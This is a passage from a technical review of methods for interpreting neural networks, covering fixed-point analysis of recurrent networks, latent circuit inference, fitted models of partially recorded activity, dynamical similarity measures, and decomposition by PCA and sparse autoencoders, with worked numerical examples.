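Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested the reduced description by predicting the next state from the linear system at the nearest fixed point. The error was around 10% of the size of the state, which is hard to judge without a baseline. The state often changes little from one word to the next, so a prediction of no change might also have a small error. Over many steps, the errors accumulated until the predicted path diverged from the real one, which made the linearised LSTM a much less accurate classifier than the original. A linear system can still do most of this task, since a linear recurrent model trained directly on it came within about 3% of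 the LSTM.

The running score also leaves out word order, so it can't explain how a network would handle "not bad". A classifier that only counts words ignores order too, yet it got 93.4% of Yelp reviews right, compared with 95.8% for the best recurrent network. On IMDB film reviews, it beat all four recurrent networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found nearly the same mechanism across architectures and datasets, which they take as a hint that different networks converge on the same solution. It is equally plausible that the mechanisms are similar because these datasets require little more than counting words.

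*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) studies recurrent networks that work out what a user wants, such as adding a song to a playlist. The network's state moves from the centre of the space to one of several outer regions, one for each intent. The number and type of fixed points varied with the kind of recurrent unit and the size of the network, so two networks can separate the same intents with different sets of fixed points. The paper also distinguishes the separation of the regions from their alignment with the output weights. A network can have a clear internal variable for an intent and still answer wrongly because its output weights are poorly aligned with that variable.

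### Selecting one of two inputs

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) studies a task in which the network has to ignore some of its evidence, whereas in the sentiment task every word counts towards the same score. Monkeys watched coloured dots that moved mostly left or right, and a cue indicated whether to report the direction or the colour. The researchers recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, and trained a recurrent network on an equivalent task. The network received noisy motion and colour signals and a context signal, and had to output +1 or −1.

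Both signals moved the network's state by similar amounts in both contexts. The network therefore did not use one obvious solution, which is to block the irrelevant signal before it reaches the part that accumulates evidence.

Fixed-point analysis showed how the network ignored the irrelevant input. In each context, the network had a line attractor with a stable point at each end, one for each possible answer. The two lines were nearly parallel, but the left eigenvector, which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector, changed direction with context. It pointed along the relevant input and at right angles to the irrelevant one.

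The two-unit example can reproduce this. Let unit 1 receive motion and unit 2 receive colour. In the motion context, use the earlier Jacobian in which unit 2 copies unit 1. In the colour context, let unit 1 copy unit 2 instead:

$$J_{\text{motion}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{colour}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In both contexts, the fixed points lie on a line along (1, 1), and a motion pulse takes the state to (1, 0). In the motion context, the state settles at (1, 1), so its position on the line records the pulse. In the colour context, it returns to (0, 0). A linear network could not switch like this, because its Jacobian never changes. In a nonlinear network, the context signal moves units to different parts of their activation functions, which changes the Jacobian.

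Mante and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in the trained network by starting it at a fixed point, applying a brief pulse of motion or colour, and watching the state settle. When the context made the pulsed input relevant, the state settled further along the line, but in the other context it moved along the line at first and then moved back. The linear approximation closely matched the full network's response, so this result is better evidence of use than the one-step errors in the sentiment study.

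A probe could therefore decode an irrelevant motion signal while it is present, even though the signal has no lasting effect on the answer. Even a large movement of the network's state along the direction that stores the decision doesn't prove that the movement will affect the answer.

For a brain, the same analysis is less certain. Suppose s is the selection vector in a context and i is the direction in which an input pushes the state. The difference in the input's lasting effect between two contexts is

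$$\Delta(s \cdot i) = \Delta s \cdot \bar{i} + \bar{s} \cdot \Delta i,$$

where Δ marks a difference between the contexts and a bar marks an average over them. The first term comes from a change in the recurrent dynamics and the second from a change in the input. As *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* explains, even a large change in the input affects decisions only if it lies along $\bar{s}$, so a small but well-aligned change could be enough. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear models to prefrontal recordings and found that both explanations fitted equally well. With an artificial network, researchers can calculate s and i directly from the weights in each context, so they don't have to choose between these explanations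 by fit alone.

### Linear models trained with the network

Standard linearisation leaves it unclear which fixed point to use for a given state, and its errors accumulate over long sequences. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) tried to solve both problems in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*. A switching linear system follows one set of linear rules at a time and switches between sets as it runs.

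Their version has its own state $a_t$. A second network, E, takes the previous state and proposes a point $e_t = E(a_{t-1})$ around which to linearise. The state then follows

$$a_t = e_t + J(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J_{\text{in}}(e_t)\,x_t,$$

where both Jacobians belong to the recurrent network. Smith and colleagues train everything together. The loss adds the errors that the recurrent network and the linear system each make on the task, a penalty that pushes $e_t$ towards a fixed point, and another that keeps $a_t$ close to the recurrent network's state.

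They tested this on a version of the three-bit memory task, using a network with 100 hidden units. The combined system learned eight fixed points, one for each memory. At each point, typically two or three eigenvalues lay within 0.025 of 1, which means memory times of about 40 steps or more. The linear system simulated entire trials with much less error than standard linearisation had when predicting only one step ahead from the true previous state.

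The penalties that produce this improvement also change the recurrent network's weights, so the method explains a network trained to be easy to linearise. A network trained on the task alone might solve it differently. Freezing an existing network and training only E would determine which fixed point to use, but it would not make the linear approximation more accurate.

### Small circuits inside large networks

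Fixed points show how the state moves but not which connections make it move that way. Langdon and Engel (2025) address this in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*. They assume that a large network's activity h comes from a much smaller circuit with activity c:

$$h \approx Qc, \qquad \dot{c} = -c + \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{\text{rec}}\,c + w_{\text{in}}\,x).$$

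The dot means rate of change. Each column of Q gives the pattern across the large network that corresponds to one node of the small circuit. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The method fits Q and the circuit's weights so that the circuit reproduces both the network's activity and the correct outputs.

If the fit is exact, the small circuit's connections are already present in the large network's recurrent weights W, because

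$$Q^{\top} W Q = w_{\text{rec}}.$$

In the two-unit running total, for example, Q is the single column (1, 1)/√2, and the formula gives a one-node circuit whose connection to itself has weight 1. By the same relation, adding δ to the connection from node j to node i in the small circuit corresponds to adding $\delta\, q_i q_j^{\top}$ to W, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are columns of Q. Lowering the one-node circuit's weight by 0.01 thus lowers all four weights in the two-unit network to 0.495, which causes the slow leak described earlier.

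Langdon and Engel trained a network of 50 units on the motion-and-colour task and fitted a circuit with eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. The circuit explained 96% of the variance in the network's activity on test data. Each context node inhibits the nodes for the irrelevant feature. The fit used only the network's activity and outputs, but the inferred connections correlated at 0.89 with values calculated from the network's weights.

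A good fit doesn't show that the network works this way, so they also changed the weights. Weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes should make colour influence the answer when only motion matters. Weakening the connection from the red node to the "right" node should reduce the number of rightward choices in the colour context. Both changes had the predicted kind of effect in the large network. The circuit predicts which kind of error should appear in which context, as a hypothesised algorithm does in causal abstraction.

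Langdon and Engel also compared the circuit's direction for motion with that of a linear decoder. The motion signal was equally strong along the decoder's direction whether or not motion was relevant, but it was much weaker along the circuit's direction when motion was irrelevant. They then pushed the network's state by the same amount along each direction. The push along the circuit's direction changed the network's choices, while the push along the decoder's direction had little effect.

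Langdon and Engel also found the selection vector in their networks, and they regard it as a local linear description of the inhibition that suppresses irrelevant inputs. This would reconcile the suppression with the earlier finding that both inputs reach the network in either context. Their method also found suppression in the monkeys' recordings. When they forbade connections between the circuit's nodes, the suppression became weaker, as in previous analyses. The fitted directions covered only 11% and 7% of the variance in the two monkeys' recordings, and nobody could test them by changing the brain's connections. The suppression was weaker on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which is correlational evidence that it plays a role in the task.

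To see how much the mechanism varies, they trained 200 networks from different starting weights and fitted 100 circuits to each. The ten best fits for the same network had nearly identical connections, with an average correlation of 0.98. Across networks, the circuits fell into three groups that differed in how symmetrically they treated the inputs, but all three suppressed the irrelevant input. The researcher still has to choose the number of nodes and assign their inputs and outputs, so the circuit may have no node for an intermediate variable that nobody anticipated.

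### Variables that the task requires

For some tasks, it is possible to prove what a network's state must contain, as Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) do in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*. In their setting, a network receives repeated noisy observations of a hidden point with D coordinates and must give the probability that the point lies on a particular side of each of several straight boundaries.

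If the network gives the correct probabilities, each one determines how far the best estimate of the point is from a boundary. Suppose there is one coordinate, the boundary is at 0, and the average of the observations has a standard error of 0.5. A probability of 84% then means that the estimate is one standard error above the boundary, at 0.5. With D coordinates, D boundaries in independent directions are enough to determine the whole estimate. This requires noisy observations, because without noise every probability would be 0 or 1, whatever the distance.

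The theorem shows that the estimate can be decoded from the network's state. Since the network computes its answers from its state, anything an observer can work out from the answers must also be recoverable from the state. This doesn't show that the network stores the estimate as a variable and uses it to compute its answers. Evidence for that comes from the trained recurrent networks, which stored the estimate of a two-coordinate point on a two-dimensional continuous attractor, the two-number equivalent of a line attractor. Vafidis and colleagues also trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on the task and could decode the estimate from them, but a transformer has no single recurrent update whose fixed points could provide the same evidence.

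### State-space models and transformers

State-space models, a modern alternative to transformers, are better suited to this kind of analysis. Their hidden state follows a linear rule, $\dot{h} = Ah + Bx$, so researchers can read the memory times directly from the weights without searching for fixed points. Mamba, a widely used model of this kind, also lets the current input change the rule. The equations in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) include the factor by which one channel's record of word j has faded by word l:

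$$\exp\Big(-a\sum_{k=j+1}^{l}\Delta(x_k)\Big).$$

Here each channel has its own a, and Δ depends on each word in between. If aΔ is 0.01 for every word, the memory lasts about 100 words. A single word with aΔ = 5 leaves less than 1% of the memory. The memory time therefore depends on the text as well as the weights, so a researcher has to measure it on realistic inputs.

These factors can also rule out variables. Parity, which extends XOR to sequences of any length, is whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. A network can track it with a single number that it multiplies by −1 after each 1 and by +1 after each 0. This multiplier must depend on the input and sometimes be negative, and *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) argues that a state-space model needs both properties together to track parity. The exponential in Mamba's rule is always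 positive, so a researcher shouldn't expect to find a running parity stored in this simple form.

Transformers fit the framework less well because each layer has its own weights. One can treat each layer as a time step, as *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) does, and calculate the Jacobian from one layer's hidden state to the next. But an eigenvalue of 0.99 in one layer doesn't imply a memory of 100 layers, because the next layer may erase the same direction. To follow a small change through the network, one has to multiply the Jacobians of successive layers. The average logarithm of the change's growth per layer is its Lyapunov exponent, and zero means the change neither grows nor fades overall. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes work in which normalisation layers, which rescale the hidden state, keep the largest exponent close to zero. This helps explain how information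 can survive through many layers, but doesn't identify what the information is.

The residual-stream study reports that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobian are complex in every layer of the models it examined, including Llama 3.1 8B. This percentage alone is no evidence of a learned computation, such as rotating the hidden states. A matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers the size of Llama's Jacobian (4,096 by 4,096) has about 99% complex eigenvalues on average.

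*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a further problem with averaging, in a method that uses average Jacobians to translate hidden states into words. The average can differ from the Jacobian on every real input. If a layer rotates a pair of coordinates by 90 degrees on half its inputs and by −90 degrees on the other half, the average Jacobian is zero. This would suggest that the layer erases both coordinates, although it preserves their information on every input. Researchers can avoid this mistake by examining the Jacobians for individual inputs before averaging them.

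## When a dynamical description misleads

A line attractor can store a variable that the network's output ignores. Suppose the two-unit network that keeps a running total still has recurrent weights of 0.5, but receives input only at unit 1, with a weight of 1, and outputs h1 − h2. The inputs 3, −1 and 2 produce the states (3, 0), (0.5, 1.5) and (3, 1). Their sums are 3, 2 and 4, so the network still keeps the running total. But the outputs are 3, −1 and 2, so the network only repeats its current input.

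The recurrent weights haven't changed, so a fixed-point search finds the same line attractor as before, and every input still leaves a lasting change along it. But the line runs along (1, 1), and the output weights (1, −1) cancel any change in that direction, so adding 10 to both activations affects neither the current output nor any later one.

Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a network stores a variable and whether it uses that variable. They can test use by shifting the network's state along the attractor and then continuing to run it. In a linear network, the weights are enough to determine whether a shift along the attractor ever affects the output. In a nonlinear network, a shift with no immediate effect can still change how the network handles later inputs.

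### Memories without attractors

The opposite mistake is to find no attractor and conclude that the network stores nothing. Suppose two units turn the state (a, b) into (−b, a) at every step. This rotates the state by 90 degrees and preserves both numbers forever, but the only fixed point is (0, 0). A decoder that reads a from unit 1 fails one step later, when unit 1 holds −b. A search for stable points or lines would miss this memory, but the memory times reveal it because the eigenvalues, i and −i, have size 1.

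Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to avoid the usual attractors. They first trained a reference network of 128 units without a penalty. They trained a second network on the same task with a penalty that increased with how well a linear map could predict the reference network's activity from the new network's. The penalty did not apply to activity that the output weights read, since two networks that solve the same task must agree there. They trained a third network to differ from both earlier ones. For comparison, they trained 40 networks without the penalty, from different starting weights.

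On the three-bit memory task, the second network had none of the usual eight stable fixed points. Its state oscillated around unstable points, yet its output still tracked the three bits with slight imperfections. The third network had a fixed point for each combination of bits, but none was stable.

In one version of the motion-and-colour task, the network outputs the running sum of the relevant input. All the ordinary networks learned a line attractor for each context on this version. The penalised networks oscillated instead and did not store the sum along slow points. In the second network, even the context was hard to decode linearly, although a nonlinear decoder recovered it well.

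In the three-bit task, a pulse arrived on each channel every ten steps on average, so the network rarely had to remember a bit for long. A third task is stronger evidence because the network had to remember an angle for up to 80 steps during training. Ordinary networks stored the angle on a ring of fixed points. In the second network, the direction that encoded the angle rotated over time, as in the two-unit example.

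Qian and Pehlevan also checked whether the new networks were just poor copies of the usual solution. Ordinary networks mostly did better under training conditions, but the second network did significantly better on the angle task when noise and memory load were both high. That difference is hard to explain if both kinds of network work the same way.

### What ordinary training tends to find

There is good evidence that networks trained normally on these tasks share a mechanism. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: three-bit memory, generating sine waves of a requested frequency, and context-dependent addition. The networks covered four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four regularisation strengths and 30 random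 seeds.

The networks were compared in two ways. The first used linear maps to align the activity of two networks on the same inputs. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and activation function, and a trained network could resemble an untrained one more than it resembled a trained network with a different activation function. The second compared the arrangement of fixed points. For the memory task, each network was started near each fixed point 100 times, and a graph was made of where the state ended up. These graphs were very similar across architectures.

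Agreement was less complete for context-dependent addition. All architectures had approximate line attractors, but the arrangement of these attractors still clustered by activation function. Simple recurrent networks stored the sum along one direction, while gated networks spread it over many. The comparison also required equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the memory networks that didn't have the most common number. These were fewer than 10% of the total, but they were the ones most likely to work differently.

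The two studies are compatible. Ordinary training on these tasks usually produced attractors in the 2,880 networks, so attractors are a good first hypothesis for a new network. But the penalised networks show that the tasks don't require attractors, so solving the task is no evidence that a particular network has them. Ordinary training also doesn't always converge on one solution. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that it produced a range of solutions, only some of which encoded information in the phase of an oscillation.

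### Settings that change the answer

Even in a network that does use an attractor, the analysis can miss it if the inputs are wrong. Consider one unit with the update

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1} + x_t + c - 1),$$

where c is a signal that stays at 1 throughout a trial. Without further input x, every non-negative activation is then a fixed point, so the unit can store a number. If the researcher sets all inputs to zero, including c, the activation falls by 1 at each step until it reaches 0. The search finds a single fixed point and no memory. Maheswaranathan and colleagues avoided this by keeping constant inputs, such as the context signal, and setting only the varying ones to zero.

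Finding fixed points with the input held constant doesn't help when the computation depends on inputs that keep changing. A network controlling an arm receives new sensory signals with every movement. Its fixed points for one constant input show where the state would go if those signals stopped changing, which may never happen during the task.

The tolerance for slow points also matters. In the leaky version of the running total, with recurrent weights of 0.495, a state on the line with total T has

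$$q = 2.5 \times 10^{-5}\, T^2.$$

Qian and Pehlevan report points with q from 5 × 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁹. The same leaky network appears to have a line attractor covering totals from about −4.5 to 4.5 at the loosest of these tolerances, but only totals within 0.006 of zero at the strictest.

Since q also depends on the scale of the activations, no single cut-off suits every network. A more informative test is to convert q into a speed, √(2q) per step, and check whether the state could drift far enough within a trial to change the network's answer.

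Researchers often plot a network's activity along its principal components, the directions in which it varies most, but these plots can hide the variable that determines the output. Suppose the network that repeats its current input receives independent inputs with mean 0 and equal variance. After 50 inputs, the first principal component accounts for 98% of the variance across trials and shows little but the unused total. The output depends almost entirely on the other 2%. Qian and Pehlevan therefore plotted the three-bit networks along their output directions as well as their principal components.

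Some networks compute without any useful fixed point. Suppose that in a chain of three units, unit 1 takes the current input, unit 2 copies unit 1's previous value, and unit 3 copies unit 2's. After the inputs 3, −1 and 2, the state is (2, −1, 3), and the activations sum to the correct total, 4. The only fixed point is (0, 0, 0). All three eigenvalues are 0, which gives a memory time of 0, although the chain holds each input perfectly for three steps. Eigenvalues describe how activity eventually fades, but this computation ends before that description applies.

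### Models fitted to some of the units

Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the neurons in most circuits. They often train a model to reproduce the recordings and then analyse the model's dynamics. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on artificial networks whose mechanisms were known.

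One network added up its input with a line attractor, and the other used a long chain like the one above, with extra connections from every stage to the last. Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted a linear model with five internal dimensions to each recording. Both fitted models reproduced the recordings very well, and both had a line attractor. An earlier criterion for an approximate line attractor was that a network's slowest time constant be more than twice the next slowest. The ratio was above 64 in both fitted models, even though the chain has no slow direction. A model with only five dimensions can't contain a long chain, so it can reproduce a long memory only by making one direction decay slowly.

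The error doesn't need a long chain. Qian and colleagues derive what a linear model learns from an unlimited recording of a network driven by noise. With negligible regularisation, the estimated recurrent weights are

$$\hat{A} = P B S P^{\top}\,(P S P^{\top})^{-1},$$

where B contains the true weights, S is the covariance of the activity, and P selects the recorded units. Suppose unit 1 drives unit 2 with weight w and there are no other connections. If the researcher records only unit 2, the formula gives it a connection to itself of weight

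$$\frac{w^2}{w^2 + 2}.$$

The true weight is 0, but for w = 4 the estimate is 0.89, which makes unit 2's memory appear nine times longer than it is. Unit 2's activity persists because unit 1 keeps driving it, but in the model the persistence comes from unit 2 itself. Recording both units removes the error.

This bias depends on the true connections. Qian and colleagues found that when these connections are symmetric, partial recording creates no false attractors, and models of real line attractors recovered those attractors. In nonlinear networks, partial recording could add stable fixed points and repeating cycles that the original network lacked.

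*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) reports that reconstructions from very few neurons can also be erratic, differing widely from the true dynamics even when the researcher knows the underlying equations. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) argues from tests on a classic model of the nerve impulse that recovering a system's hidden states isn't enough either.

Knowing the wiring can help a fitted model capture how groups of neurons interact. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compared two fitted models of a simulated zebrafish. The first largely missed the influence of one group of neurons on another and replaced it with false recurrent activity within the second group. The other model was given a map of which connections existed between the groups, but not their strengths, and recovered the sign and pattern of the interactions.

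Someone studying an artificial network can avoid this problem by recording every unit. The problem returns if they fit a dynamical model only to the leading principal components or to one of several interacting layers, because the omitted activity then has the same effect as unrecorded units.

### Testing fitted models against known networks

Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of test into a shared set of datasets and measures in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*. They train a network on a task, simulate neural spikes from its activity, fit other models to those spikes, and compare the models with the original network. The first version included three-bit memory, a collection of 15 cognitive tasks, and control of a simulated arm. The final version, *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (2026), adds a memory task based on oscillations and a matching task with nearly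 chaotic dynamics.

It scores models on three criteria:

| Criterion | Comparison with the original network | Substitute for real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Predicted and true firing rates | Prediction of spikes from neurons withheld from the model |
| Simplicity | How well the true state predicts the model's state | How well the model's predicted rates determine its own state |
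| Input accuracy | Inferred and true inputs | None |

The simplicity scores detect features of a model that the original network lacks. Versteeg and colleagues fitted 35 models with 2 to 64 internal dimensions to the three-bit network, giving them the true inputs. The smallest models failed to reproduce the activity, while the largest reproduced it well but added such features. For both reconstruction and simplicity, the substitute score closely followed the score based on the true network, which is encouraging for work on brains.

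A fitted model can score higher on reconstruction while describing the mechanism less accurately. In the oscillation task, the original network shifts the phase of its oscillation to remember which of two signals it received. The fitted models instead represented the signals with different average levels of activity. As these models grew, their reconstruction score rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but their simplicity score fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Choosing the model with the best reconstruction would have meant choosing the one with the more misleading internal state.

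The problem is harder when the inputs are unknown. If a unit's activation jumps to 1 and stays there, the unit may be storing a brief pulse, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, or following an input that stays on, $h_t = x_t$. Versteeg and colleagues found both kinds of explanation when their models had to infer the inputs to the three-bit network. Models that inferred the inputs accurately had the expected fixed points, while the others put the memory into the inputs and had none of these points. Both could still produce almost the same activity. No score in the benchmark can detect this error without the true inputs, so interpreting real recordings requires further evidence, such as perturbations or recordings from the areas that supply the inputs.

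A model can also make the reverse mistake and build the inputs into its recurrent weights. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) fitted a model that generates separate recurrent weights for each condition. It recovered the approximate ring of fixed points in a network trained to remember an angle. In another test, they drove a known network with sine waves of different frequencies, and the eigenvalues of the fitted weights changed with the frequency. Jamkhandi and colleagues count this as a success, but the known network had the same recurrent weights at every frequency. The fitted model has no external input, so its recurrent weights had to produce the oscillations.

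### Comparing the dynamics of two networks

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a popular way to ask whether two networks work alike. It usually combines each recorded state with several earlier ones, then fits a matrix that predicts the next combination from the current one. The distance between two networks with matrices A and B is

$$d(A,B) = \min_{C}\ \lVert A - C B C^{-1} \rVert_F,$$

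where C can be any rotation or reflection and the norm is the square root of the summed squared entries. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) proposes testing such measures on simulated attractors and on networks during learning, where researchers understand the dynamics well.

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that neither a small nor a large distance settles the question. Their standard is conjugacy: two systems are conjugate if relabelling the states of one turns its update rule into the other's. The relabelling needn't be a rotation. For example, compare

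$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

the recurrent matrices of the running total and of the network in which unit 2 copies unit 1. Relabelling the state (a, b) as ((a + b)/2, a) turns the first rule into the second, so they are conjugate. But the best rotation or reflection still leaves a distance of 0.77, which is large for matrices whose own norms are 1 and 1.41.

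The distance can also be too small. Godara and colleagues describe systems that are not conjugate even though a generalised rotation matches their exact, infinite-dimensional linear descriptions. They propose searching only for matrices that correspond to a real relabelling of states. In tests on a family of simple one-variable systems, their method recognised relabelled copies that DSA treated as different. However, they gave the method a set of candidate relabellings that included the right one, and a researcher comparing two trained networks wouldn't have such a set.

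This affects how to interpret the alternative solutions. Qian and Pehlevan found that DSA placed the penalised networks much further from the ordinary ones than the ordinary ones were from each other. On its own, this distance would be weak evidence of a different mechanism. The missing stable points and the different performance under noise are more convincing.

Conjugacy is also limited because it doesn't account for the output. The network that reports its running total and the one that only repeats its current input have the same recurrent matrix, so both DSA and a perfect test of conjugacy would classify their dynamics as identical, even though only the first network uses the total.

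### Following paths to the output

Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, include the input and output weights in the analysis. They treat the whole network as a graph and multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output. An input that arrived j steps ago reaches the output along paths with j + 2 connections, so longer paths carry earlier inputs. They then add the products for all paths, counting longer paths less.

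In the network that repeats its current input, the direct path through unit 1 contributes 1. The two paths from the input one step earlier contribute 0.5 (through unit 1 twice) and −0.5 (through unit 1 and then unit 2), so they cancel. The paths from all earlier inputs also cancel. The sum therefore shows that the output does not depend on the stored total, which the fixed points could not show.

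Sharma and colleagues trained ten networks on each of four tasks with 16 inputs in four groups, then compared the path sums with the best possible map from inputs to outputs. The table gives the average correlations for the path sums and for the recurrent weights alone.

| Task | Path sums | Recurrent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average each group | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Subtract between groups | 0.99 | 0.19 |
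| Add across groups | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Multiply across groups | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The second column is a poor baseline because hidden units are numbered arbitrarily, and renumbering them would change the correlation without changing what the network does. In a more informative experiment, the network received useful signals on alternate steps and noise on the others. The expected grouping appeared in the paths that carried signals but largely disappeared in those that carried noise.

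Path sums show which inputs can affect which outputs, and after how long, but they don't identify the variables in between. Two networks with the same path sums could store quite different quantities. The sums also treat the network as linear, so they don't change with context. The motion-and-colour network uses one set of weights to let through different inputs in different contexts, so a researcher would have to multiply the Jacobians from actual runs instead.

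## Variables proposed by unsupervised decomposition

Path sums, like most of the methods so far, leave the researcher to guess which variables lie between input and output. Unsupervised decomposition removes the need to guess by computing a list of directions from recorded activations, each of which is a candidate variable. The directions depend on what the method optimises. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions with the most variance, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct each activation accurately from a few directions. Both objectives are defined without reference to the network's task.

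### Directions of greatest variance

PCA finds the unit vector w that maximises Var(w · h), the variance of the activations h along w. It then finds the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the directions already found, and repeats this step until there are as many directions as dimensions.

In the four-unit XOR network, each unit has a variance of 1/4, so the total is 1. Since h1 and h2 always agree, the variance along (h1 + h2)/√2 is 1/2. The first principal component is therefore A XOR B, the variable the network uses, and it accounts for 50% of the variance. C and A account for 25% each, and because these shares are equal, PCA can return any two perpendicular mixtures of C and A as its next two components.

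Multiplying h3 by 3 leaves every output the same, because no later computation uses h3, but it raises the variance of C to 9/4 and the total variance to 3. C then has the largest share of the variance, at 75%, and the share of A XOR B falls to 17%.

Rescaling all units to equal variance would put A XOR B first, but only because the network stores it twice. If the network stored two more copies of C, C would come first even at equal scales. PCA is a reasonable way to see what dominates a layer's activity, but it does not reliably rank variables by importance.

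### More properties than dimensions

PCA can't return more directions than a layer has dimensions, which is a problem if the layer is in superposition and packs in more properties than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* studied this packing in small networks that squeeze a list of properties f through a narrow layer and try to recover it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the model as

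$$x = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x + b).$$

Each column of W is the direction for one property, and the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW show how much the properties interfere with each other.

When properties are rarely active, the trained networks arrange the properties' directions in regular shapes, such as a pentagon. In the pentagon, five properties share two dimensions, and neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If only one property is active, with a value of 1, the readings are 1 for that property, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying a ReLU sets the four inactive properties' readings to zero and reduces the active property's reading to 0.69.

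The scheme fails when two properties that aren't neighbours are active together. Each then has a value of only 0.19, which the bias removes, while the inactive property between them has a value of 0.62, which remains. The output therefore includes one property that is absent and omits two that are present. If such coincidences are rare enough, representing five properties with occasional errors may be more useful than representing only two without errors.

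PCA cannot identify the five properties in the pentagon example. If the properties are independent and equally common, the activations vary equally in every direction of the plane, so no direction stands out. Researchers also cannot determine from activations alone whether a real layer is in superposition. Shi and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on which properties the researcher lists, how much error they tolerate and which decoders they allow.

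### Rebuilding activations from a few parts

An SAE tries to undo superposition. It turns a hidden state h into a longer list of feature activations z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the state from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function σ, often a ReLU, keeps the activations from going negative. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, scaled to length 1. In the basic version, training minimises

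$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

where a larger λ favours sparser descriptions at the price of a worse reconstruction. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. To work out what a feature means, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, or have a language model describe them.

The XOR network shows that this objective can favor the wrong features even when the reconstruction is perfect. An SAE with three features could assign one each to A XOR B, C and A. An SAE with seven could assign one to each hidden state other than all zeros. Both reconstruct every state exactly, but the three-feature dictionary has 1.5 features active on average and a mean penalty of 1.71λ, while the seven-feature dictionary has 0.875 active and a mean penalty of 1.29λ. The objective therefore favors the larger dictionary, although none of its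 features is A XOR B. Four of them are active when A XOR B is 1, each for a different combination of C and A. Ablating any one of these four makes the answer wrong on only one input in eight, so the variable that determines every answer would look like four minor ones.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have separate features for blue and for square, while a large one has a single feature for blue squares, because one active feature is sparser than two.

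Training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the feature directions of a first can test whether the first SAE's features break down into smaller parts. In one experiment, the first SAE had 49,152 features for a layer of GPT-2 small, and the second approximated each of those features' directions using about four of its own 2,304 features. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they leave much of the original features unexplained.

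Small dictionaries have the opposite fault of leaving things out. Leask and colleagues moved features one at a time from an SAE with 1,536 features into one with 768. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE, such as one that responded to the phrase "make sure", tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. No size avoids both faults, so Leask and colleagues suggest trying several and choosing one to suit the intended use. This is sensible when there is a specific use in mind, but it doesn't help someone looking for unknown variables choose a size.

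### Dictionaries from different runs

Features also change when only the random starting weights differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. All the SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order, so these figures exclude any instability caused by changing the data or its order.

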